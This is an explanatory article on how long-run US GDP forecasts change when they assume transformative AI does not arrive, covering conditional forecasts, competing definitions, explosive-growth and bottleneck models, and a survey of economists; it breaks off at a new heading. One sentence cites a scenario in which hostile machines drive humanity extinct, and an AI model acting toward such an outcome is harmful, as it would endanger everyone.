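# When long-range economic forecasts should assume that transformative AI does not arrive

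## What does it mean to forecast the economy on the assumption of no transformative AI?

Governments, pension funds and climate researchers need some idea of how large the economy will be decades from now. A typical question is what the real gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States will be in 2050. GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and "real" means adjusted for inflation. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked leading economists how fast US real GDP would grow. The median answer was about 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, GDP would reach $43.7 trillion in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, which has the same title.

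Forecasters could instead be asked what real GDP will be in 2050 if transformative AI (TAI) has not arrived by then. TAI is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. The economists who answered 2.5 percent had to allow for the possibility of TAI, along with wars, recessions and an ageing population. The conditional question would have let them set TAI aside and consider only the other factors. Someone who is sure that TAI will not come before 2050 would give the same number for both questions, while someone who thinks it likely and expects it to speed up growth would give a lower number for the conditional one.

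### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A no-TAI forecast is a conditional forecast whose condition is that TAI has not arrived by a stated date. A conditional forecast estimates a quantity given that some stated event does or does not happen. The forecaster discards the futures in which the condition fails and spreads the probability over those that remain. An unconditional forecast of the same quantity covers every future the forecaster thinks possible, weighted by its probability. Karger and colleagues also call this an "all-things-considered" forecast, meaning that respondents should draw on all their views about AI and everything else.

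One equation links the two kinds. Let Y be the quantity in question, here real GDP in 2050, and let p be the probability that TAI arrives by 2050. E[Y] stands for the expected value of Y, the average over all futures weighted by their probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Then

E[Y] = p·E[Y | TAI] + (1−p)·E[Y | no TAI]

To see why the identity holds, imagine a forecaster who writes a thousand equally likely versions of 2050 on cards, each with its own GDP figure, and sorts them into two piles, one with TAI and one without. If 200 cards land in the TAI pile, p is 0.2. The average GDP over all thousand cards equals 0.2 times the average of the TAI pile plus 0.8 times the average of the other pile.

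Moving one term across gives a version that is easier to use:

E[Y] − E[Y | no TAI] = p·(E[Y | TAI] − E[Y | no TAI])

The left side is the gap between the unconditional forecast and the no-TAI forecast. The right side is the probability of TAI multiplied by the difference TAI makes. The two forecasts can therefore be far apart even if the forecaster thinks TAI is quite unlikely, as long as the difference in the brackets is large enough.

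The unconditional forecast need not be higher than the forecast that assumes no TAI. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr sketch one path for US GDP per person in which machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends, and another in which hostile machines drive humanity extinct. A forecaster who put enough weight on the extinction path would expect less output overall than if they assumed no TAI.

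The identity holds for averages, but surveys mostly report medians, which do not combine in this way. The middle card of the whole thousand need not sit at the weighted average of the two piles' middle cards. The full distributions do combine this way. For any level of GDP, the chance of ending up below it is p times the chance in the TAI pile plus (1−p) times the chance in the other pile. Forecasters call the combined distribution a mixture.

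For a question about 2050, a future in which TAI arrives in 2051 counts as a no-TAI future, so "no TAI by 2050" is a much weaker condition than "no TAI ever". In that future, people in 2049 might well see TAI coming, and save, invest and borrow accordingly.

### Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it as "our term" for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The organisation wanted to know how large AI's effects could be, and defining the term by those effects let it set aside whether a machine thinks like a person or has feelings.

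Because that wording leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that people come to see as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
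- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The second description is about what AI *could* do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. So the detailed definition mixes capability with effect, and Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other.

Readers tend to underestimate how big a change the term denotes. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who met the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually means something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history and found that the shift after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the shift around any other event on the chart, including the Black Death and the two world wars.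 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise rank the industrial revolution above electricity and the internal combustion engine. A forecast that assumes no TAI can therefore still include AI that matters about as much as electricity did.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all cognitive work as well as people can, though sources differ on how capable it must be. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023) requires it to do all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Karger and colleagues require it to outperform the vast majority of current workers, especially in white-collar jobs. One could check whether an AI meets either definition by testing it. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal 2024) likewise treats AGI as a term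 about the technology, in contrast to transformative AI (TAI), which concerns outcomes.

Economists who work on TAI have looked for a measurable definition, but they have chosen different measures. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes a draft report in which Ajeya Cotra counts AI as transformative if it makes world output grow by about 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times today's rate. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal later chose growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they set the threshold at a minimum of three to five times the historical rate. Trammell and Korinek's test is whether AI lets capital substitute for labour closely enough that capital alone can drive growth.

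Even one group of authors can define TAI in different ways. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* recounts how the same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, described TAI by its abilities to the speakers at a conference they organised in September 2025. They called it a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase borrowed from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They then told the speakers to assume that such a technology exists and to work out what follows, including whether it sets off an industrial revolution.

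### How the definitions can disagree about one world

People already disagree about whether the world of late 2026 has transformative AI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has declared that AGI is here. Four academics wrote in *Nature* that, by reasonable standards, there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Yet nobody thinks that world output is growing by 20 percent a year. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) compares Huang's claim with real interest rates, where economists would look for signs of explosive growth. Transformative AI may already have arrived if it is defined by its capabilities, but not if it is defined by its economic effects.

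Some economists expect that gap to last. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that economic transformation is triggered by thresholds of coordination among AI agents as well as by the skills of each agent.

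TAI could also arrive without AGI. Karnofsky imagines AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, while lacking many other human abilities. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters answering *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) estimated the gap between AGI and the first year in which world GDP is 25 percent higher than in any year before. Their median estimate put that growth about four years after AGI, but they gave a one-in-four chance that it would come first, by about two years or more.

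The choice of definition affects what a conditional forecast is about. For Huang, "GDP in 2050 if AGI has not arrived" describes something that can no longer happen, while "GDP in 2050 if TAI has not arrived" is still an open question. Definitions based on AI's effects rather than its capabilities also set different thresholds. World economic growth of 10 percent a year might well meet the productivity threshold but would plainly fall short of Cotra's. Two forecasters who agree about every possible future can therefore publish different no-TAI forecasts, because the one using the higher threshold counts more fast-growing futures as no-TAI and should expect more output without TAI.

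Some authors define TAI by the share of human tasks that machines can do, for example 80 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the list of human tasks changes as machines take tasks over, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800. A forecaster who uses such a definition therefore has to say whose tasks count, and from which year.

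### Four meanings of "assuming no TAI"

Suppose a finance ministry writes, "Assuming no transformative AI, real GDP will be $40 trillion in 2050." Readers could interpret this in at least four ways.

The ministry may be using conditional probability, meaning that it expects GDP to average $40 trillion across the possible futures without TAI. This commits it to a number that anyone can compare with the outcome if 2050 comes without TAI. If TAI arrives, the forecast no longer applies. Karger and colleagues come close to this when they ask for GDP growth given "slow" progress, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and also ask how likely that scenario is.

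The ministry may instead be stating a modelling assumption. Its economists needed a rule for how technology advances, and they picked one that doesn't allow for TAI. They could have done so without estimating the probability of TAI, or even considering it. Most of the papers Davidson read that project world output to 2100 set the path of technology outside the model, typically by assuming that it advances at a constant exponential rate.

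Or the $40 trillion is part of a scenario, a future that the ministry describes so that people can think about it or compare it with others. A scenario has no probability unless someone assigns one. For example, Wynne and Derr plot a path to 2050 on which US living standards keep rising at about their historical rate of 1.9 percent a year, but they don't give a probability that the economy will follow it.

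Finally, the sentence could be a causal claim that GDP would be $40 trillion if somebody stopped TAI from arriving. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares its scenarios with an economy without any AI, and finds that in the mildest scenario AI makes GDP in 2030 1.6 percent higher.

Only the conditional forecast can go into the identity as E[Y | no TAI]. A model with steady technology may give a similar figure, but the modeller then has to argue that its other inputs, such as population and investment, are also what one would expect if TAI failed to appear. A scenario gives one path, while the identity requires an average over many. A forecast of what would happen if TAI were prevented can also differ from the conditional forecast, because whatever kept TAI away, such as a war, may have changed the economy too. Authors often switch between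 these meanings without noticing, because the wording is the same and the numbers often are too.

Two questions remain about the conditional forecast. How much does assuming no TAI change the forecast for GDP and for other quantities, such as interest rates and share prices? And when is it appropriate to use the conditional forecast to make a decision or publish a projection, even though TAI might arrive?

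## How much can transformative AI change a long-run forecast?

Over a few decades, compound growth can create a large gap in output between a future with TAI and one without it. An economy that produces 100 units today will produce about 164 units in 25 years if it grows by 2 percent a year, and about 1,083 if it grows by 10 percent a year.

Suppose a forecaster expects the slow path without TAI and the fast path with it, and gives TAI a 20 percent chance. The no-TAI forecast is 164. The unconditional mean is

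0.8 × 164 + 0.2 × 1,083 ≈ 348

The mean forecast is 348 units, more than double the no-TAI forecast of 164, even though the forecaster gives TAI only a 20 percent chance. The fast path, in which TAI arrives, accounts for 217 of the 348 units, or 62 percent. The median stays at 164 because the slow path has an 80 percent chance.

Averaging growth rates instead of levels hides much of this. The forecaster's expected growth rate is 3.6 percent, but an economy growing steadily at that rate reaches only 242 after 25 years. The mean level is higher because growth compounds, so each extra percentage point of growth adds more to the final level than the one before it.

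### How the median, the mean and the 90th percentile respond

Real forecasts allow for output to be higher or lower than expected, with or without TAI. Suppose output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 124 and 204 without TAI, and anywhere between 583 and 1,583 with it. The averages are still 164 without TAI and 1,083 with it. The table shows how the forecast changes as the probability of TAI rises. The 90th percentile is the level that output has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

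| Probability of TAI | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | Share of the mean from TAI futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 166 | 210 | 200 | 26% |
| 15% | 171 | 302 | 916 | 54% |
| 20% | 174 | 348 | 1,083 | 62% |
| 30% | 181 | 440 | 1,250 | 74% |
| 40% | 191 | 532 | 1,333 | 81% |
| 45% | 197 | 578 | 1,361 | 84% |
| 55% | 674 | 670 | 1,401 | 89% |
| 60% | 750 | 716 | 1,416 | 91% |

The median hardly moves as the probability of TAI rises from 5 to 45 percent, and then it more than triples. The median is the middle future when all possible futures are lined up from poorest to richest. As long as TAI has less than an even chance, the middle future is one without TAI, and raising the probability only moves the median towards the richer end of that group. Once TAI is more likely than not, the middle future is one with TAI. No futures fall between the two groups, so a forecaster who goes from 49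 to 51 percent would raise the median from 202 to 603. If some futures fell in that gap, the median would climb steeply there instead of jumping.

The 90th percentile jumps in the same way when the probability of TAI passes 10 percent, because the richest tenth of futures then all have TAI. The mean instead rises steadily with the probability. In this example, TAI futures account for half of the mean once their probability reaches about 13 percent, but that figure depends heavily on the growth rate assumed for them. At 30 percent growth, output after 25 years would be about 70,000, and TAI futures would account for half of the mean at a probability of roughly 0.25 percent.

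So a median forecast of GDP is close to a no-TAI forecast if the forecaster thinks the probability of TAI is well below 50%, but a mean forecast can depend mostly on TAI even if the forecaster thinks it very unlikely. Two forecasters with the same beliefs could correctly publish different numbers, 174 as the median and 348 as the mean.

The forecast also depends on when transformative AI arrives. If the economy grows at 2 percent for 15 years and then at 10 percent for the last ten, it reaches 349 instead of 1,083. A 20 percent chance of that path gives a mean of about 201.

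### Why growth might speed up

Growth of 10 percent a year, let alone 30, has no precedent in a rich country. The argument that AI could cause it starts with why investment alone doesn't do so today. Economists usually model output as the product of labour, capital (machines, buildings and computers) and technology. If labour earns about 70 percent of income, doubling capital while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only about 23 percent, because each extra machine adds less when there are no extra workers to use it. Doubling capital and labour together would double output, but investment can't produce more workers.

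AI that could do any worker's job would remove that limit, because a company could add labour by buying computers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how cheap such AI would have to be. In their model, the economy invests a fixed fraction of its output each year in machines and AI workers. Output rises in proportion to these inputs, so the same fraction of output buys proportionally more of them the next year, even if technology doesn't improve.

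By one estimate, the hardware for an AI doing one person's work would cost about $15,000, assuming software could use computation as well as the human brain does. At that price, an economy that saved about 20 percent of its output, a normal rate for Western countries, would grow by 30 percent a year. Researchers in this field call growth of that order, about ten times today's rate, "explosive growth".

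Research adds a second mechanism, which can keep growth accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on an estimate by Bloom and co-authors that doubling research effort in the United States eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 percent, a weak return because ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research as well as the production, doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output at a given level of technology, and doubling research effort raises that output by another 25 percent. Output therefore rises to about two and a half times its original level. Each round of reinvestment then has more to work with than the last, and the growth rate rises.

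Davidson, whose 2021 report popularized this argument, thinks something similar happened for most of human history. More ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Annual growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900. This feedback loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Since then, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year. AI could restore the loop, with more output paying for more AI systems instead of more people.

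The early growth figures are rough reconstructions, and economists disagree about how well they show a smooth acceleration. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He also thought stagnation was plausible, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

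More recent work focuses on the feedback loop in research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field of research help others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy could do that, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would leave the range in which the model makes sense.

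Such models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this. Researchers can work at the same time only if someone can divide the problem into useful parts and combine the answers, and there might not be enough parts for a billion AI researchers. The article still predicts that automated research will bring a technological explosion, but probably a later one.

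### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues get very fast growth without the research loop. Their September 2026 scenarios, published by Anthropic's research institute, follow the US economy only to 2030. They calculate the rise in productivity by multiplying together labour's share of income, the fraction of tasks that AI affects, the fraction of those tasks on which people use it, and the gain on each task where they do. For the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more than productivity because businesses respond by investing in more capital.

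| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
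| Net return to capital per year | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so a forecaster using them in a mixture has to supply some. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to be able to do and how widely people would use it. When they ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was GDP growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, with half the results between 3 and 10 percent.

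Almost all of the growth in the extreme scenario comes from machines taking over existing work. Automated research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, partly because physical tasks still limit research and partly because the model leaves out the possibility that automated research improves AI itself. Korinek and colleagues therefore consider their estimate of AI's effect on innovation to be probably a lower bound.

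A forecast for 2050 depends heavily on whether such a burst of growth continues. If AI raised output by 32 percent by 2030 and growth then went back to 2 percent a year, the economy in the worked example would reach about 217 after 25 years, well above 164 but far below 1,083. The scenario doesn't show whether 217 or 1,083 is closer to the truth, because it ends while growth is still rising.

### Why bottlenecks might prevent it

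Many economists reject the worked example's premise and think that even very capable AI would leave growth close to normal, mainly because production involves many tasks that depend on each other. A hospital that can read scans instantly still needs nurses, and reading more scans doesn't make up for a lack of nurses.

Suppose half of an economy's workers do one kind of work and half do another. If AI made the first kind free and unlimited, output would double if the number of workers doing the second kind stayed the same, and quadruple if all the displaced workers moved into it. After that, growth would depend entirely on how fast people got better at the second kind. This calculation ignores capital and uses the degree of dependence between tasks that Korinek and colleagues assume.

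How much this slows growth depends on how quickly automation happens. A fourfold increase in output spread over 50 years adds less than 3 percent a year, which few people would call transformative. The same increase over five years would mean growth of 32 percent a year.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the history of automation to estimate how quickly AI could raise growth. They calculate that US productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if existing machines and workers had kept improving. Machines improve much faster than people do, so most growth comes from moving more tasks to machines. If automation continues at its historical pace, they project growth of only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automated as fast as the computer industry has,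 they project that growth would explode, but not until around 2060.

They measured which tasks businesses had automated in each period by asking ChatGPT's research tool, and they acknowledge the weakness of this evidence by calling it a "heroic measurement". More importantly, the past may not be a guide at all. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones considers, but expects automation to happen sooner than Jones allows and growth to reach at least 30 percent by then.

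Bottlenecks may also delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks, while someone using AI to do damage needs to disrupt only one essential part of the economy, for example by hacking the financial system. A forecaster who agrees should expect lower output in the early years of TAI than the growth models imply, and perhaps lower than it would be without TAI.

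According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu reaches a still lower figure by separating easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. Easy tasks have simple steps and results that anyone can check. Success in hard tasks depends on the context and may not show for a long time, so AI can learn only to imitate what an average person does. On this view, AI affects about 5 percent of output over ten years and cuts costs there by about 14 percent, which raises productivity by 0.7 percent in total, or less than 0.1 percent a year. Even if that went on for 25 years, output in the worked example would be about 167 instead of 164.

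Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. That would take output to about 195. Korinek objects to the division between easy and hard tasks, because difficulty is a matter of degree and AI will gradually take on harder tasks. Since the modest and extreme scenarios come from the same kind of multiplication as Acemoglu's estimate, the disagreement is mainly about how much work AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Acemoglu's estimate shows what happens if AI stays out of hard tasks, so it is better evidence about the economy without TAI than about whether TAI will come.

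Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, added bottlenecks to a model that predicts explosive growth and found that they made less difference than expected. In the model, built by the research group Epoch AI, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then assumed that investors were uncertain, that AI companies captured only part of the value they created, and that displaced workers couldn't switch to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent by the time AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

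The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when the largest announced project was worth $500 billion. In its standard version, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. They are unsure whether investors were badly mistaken or the model leaves out something that slows growth. They conclude that people should not be confident about whether explosive growth will happen.

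Giving the sceptics a good chance of being right reduces the effect of TAI on the mean but does not remove it. A forecaster might think that very capable AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and that, if it does, there is a 50 percent chance that bottlenecks hold growth to 2 percent. The fast path then has a probability of 10 percent, and mean output is 256, which is still more than 50 percent above the no-TAI forecast. The median is 164 whether or not the forecaster gives weight to the sceptics' view.

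### When GDP fails to record the change

Even if machines took over every task, measured GDP growth might not speed up. Statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. If food makes up 20 percent of spending and its quantity rises by 10 percent, food adds 2 percentage points to growth. When a good becomes abundant, people often spend a smaller share of their money on it, so its rapid growth adds less to GDP growth.

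*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes an economy that produces only food, and 5 percent more of it each year. Someone invents the string quartet, and once performances are established, their number grows by 1 percent a year. People have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well, yet measured growth falls below 5 percent. As people tire of extra food and spend more on music, growth drops towards 1 percent.

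The same could happen after full automation. Suppose the output of every existing good doubles each year, but people spend 98 percent of their money on new goods whose quantity is not yet growing. Measured growth would then be 2 percent, the same as today. In one of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but by then people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce, so GDP growth never changes. Books work a little like this. Anyone can have as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, and readers spend their money on new titles.

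New goods can matter more to people than larger quantities of old ones. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of Nathan Rothschild, an enormously wealthy banker who died in 1836 of an infection that no amount of the goods then on sale could have cured.

Trammell presents this as a reason to doubt the link between AI and GDP, but does not expect growth to stay slow. If each robot could build one new robot a year and the economy devoted 20 percent of its robots' time to this, the number of robots would grow by 20 percent a year without any new technology. Some animals reproduce vastly faster than that. Trammell gives a one-in-three chance that a good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. Overall, Trammell thinks growth is about equally likely to peak above or below ten times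 today's rate. Growth just below that level would still be explosive by most people's standards. But Trammell also thinks regulation and slow adoption could plausibly delay such growth for two or three decades, which would be most of the time until 2050.

This makes the definition of TAI matter even more. A forecaster who counts AI as transformative only when world output grows by 20 percent a year would have to classify a fully automated economy with 2 percent measured growth as "no TAI". The GDP forecast for that scenario would look ordinary even though almost everything else about the economy would be strange.

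### What else changes if GDP does not

If Acemoglu is right that AI will affect only about 5 percent of output, other economic variables won't change much. In the modest scenario, where the effects are only slightly larger than Acemoglu estimates, labour's share of income falls by 0.6 percentage points and the return to capital rises by 0.1. But if AI takes over a lot of work and bottlenecks or new goods keep GDP growth down, wages, labour's share of income and interest rates could still change a lot.

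Labour's share depends on how much work moves from people to machines, even if the machines are barely cheaper. Korinek and colleagues consider a case where AI automates a large part of the work it touches, saves a moderate amount on each task and creates no new tasks for people, while capital is slow to expand. GDP in 2030 is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but labour income is about 7 percent lower. A GDP forecast that ignored AI would be slightly too low, while a payroll tax revenue forecast would be too high by a similar proportion. Even in their substantial scenario, labour's share falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980.

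Bottlenecks can also raise wages for people whose tasks limit the rest of production, because their work becomes more valuable. In the extreme scenario, wages outside the cognitive occupations are 34 percent higher than without AI, while those of managers, professionals and office workers are 11.5 percent lower. A forecast of the average wage would not show either change.

The average wage could rise or fall. In the extreme scenario, it is 9 percent lower than without AI if the supply of capital responds only weakly to higher returns, and 30 percent higher if investors supply as much as businesses want at the usual return. GDP is well above the no-AI path in both cases. Similarly, *The Ambiguous Economics of Full Automation* explains that full automation accelerates GDP growth across standard models, at least until one allows for new goods, but that its effect on wages differs between them.

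Interest rates can rise because businesses compete for money to build data centres and other capital. This competition raises the return to capital in all three scenarios, and it depends more on heavy investment than on fast growth. Korinek and colleagues leave out a second effect, which they say could be substantial. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. This effect would be weaker if growth stayed slow.

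Small changes in interest rates have large effects over long periods. A pension payment of 100 due in 25 years is worth 61 today at an interest rate of 2 percent. If rates rose by 1.8 percentage points, as the return to capital does in the extreme scenario, the same payment would be worth 39. A pension fund could therefore forecast 2050 GDP correctly and still badly misjudge how much money it needs now.

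## What do forecasters predict with and without rapid AI progress?

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect even very capable AI to add only about one percentage point to annual growth in the United States. Their median forecast for the late 2040s is growth of 2.0 percent a year if AI progress is slow, 3.5 percent if it is rapid, and 2.5 percent when they allow for every possibility. The slow-progress figure is the survey's closest to a no-TAI forecast, but it assumes slow progress rather than the absence of TAI.

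### Who answered, and what they had to imagine

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them finished it. Removing those who did not meet the criteria left 69 economists and 52 AI experts, about half of whom worked in industry and half in policy. They also recruited 38 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The questions took about eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

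The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American economists. This lowered the median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent and left the unconditional forecast at 2.5 percent. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as interest in AI.

Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030:

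- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can review research on almost any topic as well as a capable PhD student, and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help. People still make almost all scientific breakthroughs.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, write a novel that needs only normal editing, and manage business projects that last several days. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
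- **Rapid progress:** AI can surpass the best human minds. It shortens years of research to months or days, beats every freelance programmer, and can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots do housework and plumbing faster and more reliably than most people.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more.

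Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts, looking back from the end of 2030, would most often choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, economists gave slow progress 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. The other groups' averages for rapid progress ranged from 12.6 percent among superforecasters to 18.1 percent among the public.

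Respondents then forecast growth and other quantities, unconditionally and under each scenario. Karger and colleagues checked the answers for contradictions. For example, someone who expects growth of 2, 3 and 4 percent in the three scenarios cannot also expect 5 percent overall, because the scenarios cover every possibility. The researchers invited experts to correct such answers and dropped any that stayed contradictory.

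They also asked experts about answers that were merely unusual, such as growth above 30 percent a year, but let them keep those answers. The revisions and deletions made the forecasts slightly more cautious. For example, economists' median forecast for 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5 to 3.3 percent.

Another check compared each person's unconditional forecast with the weighted average of their scenario forecasts, but it caught only gaps of more than five times the unconditional forecast. Someone who predicted 2.5 percent growth overall would have passed even if their scenario forecasts implied 14 percent.

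### The forecasts

The table gives median forecasts of annual growth in US real GDP. "2030" and "2050" each mean the five years up to the start of that year. The ranges run from the median answer for the 10th percentile to the median answer for the 90th. Respondents gave ranges only for the unconditional and rapid forecasts.

| Group | Year | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
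| Economists | 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) |
| AI experts | 2030 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% (2.2 to 6.5) | 2.5% (1.2 to 4.4) |
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) |
| Public | 2030 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.4% (1.0 to 3.9) |
| Economists | 2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) |
| AI experts | 2050 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) | 3.0% (1.2 to 5.3) |
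| Superforecasters | 2050 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) | 2.5% (1.0 to 5.0) |
| Public | 2050 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) | 3.0% (1.0 to 5.0) |

These ranges describe how unsure a typical member of each group is, and forecasts within a group can differ by more than that. For instance, a quarter of the AI experts predict growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid.

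The economists' forecasts imply that US GDP will reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 with rapid AI progress, compared with $43.7 trillion unconditionally. Steady growth at their slow-progress forecast of 2.0 percent would produce about $38.7 trillion, 11 percent below the unconditional figure. Even when asked to assume extremely capable AI, most economists evidently don't accept the earlier worked example's premise that growth reaches 10 percent under TAI.

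According to the shorter account by Karger and colleagues, economists reasoned that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, that an ageing population and trade wars will hold growth back, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. Several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Some also thought rapid AI progress could lead to war or social collapse, which would lower GDP.

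Two features of the survey may also have kept the forecasts close to today's growth rate. Respondents saw a graph of past growth while they answered, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the graph may have influenced the answers too much. The scenarios also describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast for 2030 covers a period that ends at the start of that year, so even with rapid progress, the most capable systems might arrive too late to affect growth in that period.

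Economists expect AI to change some other quantities by more than it changes growth. These are their median forecasts for 2050:

| | Slow | Unconditional | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 59.2% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour's share of income | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10 percent of households | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Median household income | $91,864 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
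| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 25% | 40% | 62% |

Karger and colleagues use the first row to estimate how many people AI would push out of the labour force. About 62 percent of adults were in the labour force in early 2026. That share falls by 7 percentage points in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 in the slow one, and they attribute the 4.2-point difference, or roughly 10 million people, to AI.

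This treats two conditional forecasts as if they measured cause and effect. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a world with rapid progress would probably differ from a world with slow progress in other ways. Even in the slow scenario, economists expect people to use AI in a quarter of their working hours by 2050, so some of the 2.8-point fall may also be due to AI.

### Why the medians do not add up

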